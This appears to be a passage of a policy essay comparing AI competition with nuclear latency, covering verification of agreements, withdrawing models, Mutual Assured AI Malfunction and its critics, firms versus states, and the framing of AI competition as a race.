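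Proposals for international limits continue to appear, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The employees who signed the July 2026 statement on pacing were still asking governments to help develop the necessary tools. In October, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, left open whether anyone could verify an agreement and whether states would accept the monitoring. They also expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, and then counting chips would no longer be enough.

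Poor verification strengthens the incentive to pre-empt, because a developer that slows down cannot be confident that its rivals have done the same. The problem is less severe between companies in one country. The American government could inspect OpenAI and Anthropic without revealing either company's secrets to a foreign military, and evaluators such as METR have already worked inside Anthropic. Limited domestic verification is therefore more realistic than a treaty with China, although it would not reassure American companies about Chinese ones.

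### Taking a capability back

South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Its scientists kept their knowledge, but another bomb would have required new work and fissile material that inspectors were now counting.

An AI developer can also withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, as Anthropic briefly did in June 2026. But it cannot undo what users have already done with the model, and competitors may have kept enough of its answers to train their own models. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

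Being able to withdraw a model makes releasing it early less frightening, which slightly strengthens the incentive to go first. If the weights are published, rivals have less reason to fear the developer's lead because they can download the model, but governments may have more reason to stop a dangerous model before anyone publishes it.

### The difficulty of standing still

A latent nuclear state can benefit from the option to build a weapon even if it never builds one. Japan's option helps deter its enemies, and its plutonium will remain usable for a very long time. A state can therefore wait for decades while its relations with a rival improve, as Argentina and Brazil did.

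An AI model, by contrast, loses much of its commercial value once rivals match it. In the meantime, its owner has to pay for chips and researchers, and can earn that money back only by selling access to the model or using it inside the company. This gives developers a reason to use a latent capability even when no rival is threatening to act.

Developers can stop partway by restricting a model's release or using it only internally. But they often use it internally to build a better model, which is hardly waiting. Developers seem able to tolerate pauses of a few weeks, like those of 2026, but waiting for decades, as Japan has, would make a leading model worthless.

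Nuclear latency is not always safe either, as the attacks on Iran showed. But a state can safely remain latent if it convinces its rivals that it will not build a weapon.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

The closest AI equivalent to bombing an enrichment plant is sabotaging a rival's data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of such attacks to restrain governments. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

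They argue that a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence has a reason to disable the project before it succeeds. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. A state that expects this response gains little from trying to get there first, so it may slow down or negotiate.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalating series of actions:

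1. Spy on the developer's staff, messages and buildings.
2. Secretly damage the training, so that the finished model performs badly. Training runs often go wrong anyway, which would make this hard to detect.
3. Openly disable the data centre's cooling or electricity with a cyberattack.
4. Bomb the data centre or the power stations that supply it.
5. Threaten other targets or widen the conflict.

They think states should deliberately keep this vulnerability. Governments would build data centres away from cities, avoid fortifying them, and make clear which projects would provoke an attack. Inspections would help governments spare data centres that only serve ordinary customers. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar choice in 1972, when they agreed to limit missile defences so that each could still retaliate.

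Wildeford and Delaney compare this plan with seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack crosses a clear line, is visible, and has an identifiable source. The victim's weapons are very likely to survive and to reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney find that four of these features are missing for AI (a clear line, visibility, an identifiable attacker and a shared understanding) and that the other three are doubtful.

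The lack of a clear line is especially serious. A reply posted beneath their essay suggests drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. It adds that this would probably take months and that outsiders could notice and disrupt it. Events in 2026 make this look optimistic. METR could estimate Anthropic's speed-up only roughly, even from inside the company, and a foreign intelligence agency would have had much less access.

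Michael Mazarr, who edited the 1997 book on virtual nuclear arsenals, raises a different objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Nuclear peace depended on each side knowing it could not get away with striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Mazarr also doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons. A state that expected an attack might hurry to build superintelligence first, because superintelligence could help it defend itself.

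Rendall and colleagues add that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Either would make leaders reluctant to start a war over a data centre. Iran's attackers, by contrast, did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if it clearly saw a rival's AI improving itself very rapidly.

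MAIM could weaken the incentive to race if both sides could recognise a dangerous project early and believed the other would stop it. Neither condition seems to hold now. Without them, the threat of sabotage is more likely to encourage secrecy and haste.

Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, gather better intelligence, keep up technologically and make their societies harder to disrupt. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise emphasises resilience, so that a state can survive a rival's breakthrough. This approach would make coming second less damaging and so weaken the incentive to pre-empt. But as Karl Mueller acknowledges in his essay for Kreps and colleagues, a state cannot both fully protect its data centres and reassure a rival by leaving them vulnerable.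 Resilience also offers little protection if the main danger is an AI system that nobody can control.

### Companies are not states

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Common objections to the analogy are that AI is digital and hard to detect, it has many uses, and private companies lead its development. Experts also disagree about its risks, and its future course is uncertain.

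The clearest weakness in the comparison is that AI developers are companies rather than states. A company that comes second may lose customers and investors, but not a war. Sabotaging a competitor is illegal, and the victim can sue. Employees also move between AI companies, taking knowledge of their former employer's plans with them.

Above all, companies are subject to a government. India and Pakistan had no authority over them that could order both to stop at the same time. The American government could impose the same limits on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so that none of them would have to fear that restraint would leave it behind the others. Its export-control order of June 2026 showed that it could act within hours, although that order applied only to Anthropic. Unlike rival states, companies therefore have a way out of a race, provided the government is willing to use its power and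 foreign developers are not too close behind.

Companies might also accept some restrictions if doing so were profitable. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members would have to make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by using different hardware or embedding a digital mark in it. Only companies that complied could sell to member governments. This might limit the secret conversion of civilian AI to military use, but it would do little to slow a race to build better general models, which military and civilian customers both want.

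### A technology with many uses

A nuclear bomb has one main purpose and an immediate effect. The Modern War Institute contrasts this with electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread through economies. A country that uses AI well may gain more than one that invents the best model. That makes a short lead less valuable and weakens the incentive to pre-empt.

Abiri notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. James Fearon, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even AGI could reliably destroy an enemy's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, because the attacker could not test its plan realistically and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state could survive coming second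 in AI.

The main counter-argument is that automated research could turn a short delay into a large disadvantage. If AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast, as Hendrycks and colleagues consider possible, a four-month lead would equal 40 months of progress at the old pace. With the twofold speed-up that METR estimated for Anthropic, it would equal eight months. The many uses of AI are reassuring only if leads stay small when measured in progress at the old pace.

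Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it provides precise concepts, such as deterrence, and shows which policies are unlikely to transfer to AI. Hatz also finds that scholars generally avoid calling AI competition as a whole an arms race, since most AI products are not weapons.

### Talk of a race

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two countries each get 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore gets more by racing, whatever the other does.

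Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this account because racing also makes accidents, misuse and war more likely. If these dangers reduce the value of racing by 1.5, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from joint restraint. But if the other country is racing, joining in is worth 0.5, more than the 0 from holding back. With these payoffs, each country should race only if it expects the other to.

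In that situation, talk of a race can help to create one. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. However, a government racing in secret would also show few public signs of it. The United States has not consistently behaved as if it were racing either, since it has allowed some sales of powerful chips to China. Rendall and colleagues think the story of an American–Chinese race comes mostly from people and companies linked to the United States, and that China may feel compelled to race if the story spreads. Ellsberg had a similar concern about American fears of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s.

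Companies can use the same story to argue against regulation. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI warned the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri argues that leads in AI disappear too quickly to justify permanently weaker rules.

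A claim can be true even when a company benefits from it, and Chinese developers are only months behind on many tests. The evidence that competition is close is stronger than the evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, and only evidence of such a race would support treating AI as a contest that one country must win outright.

This criticism applies less well to the rivalry between American developers, who have sometimes reacted to real unreleased products, such as the first Claude.
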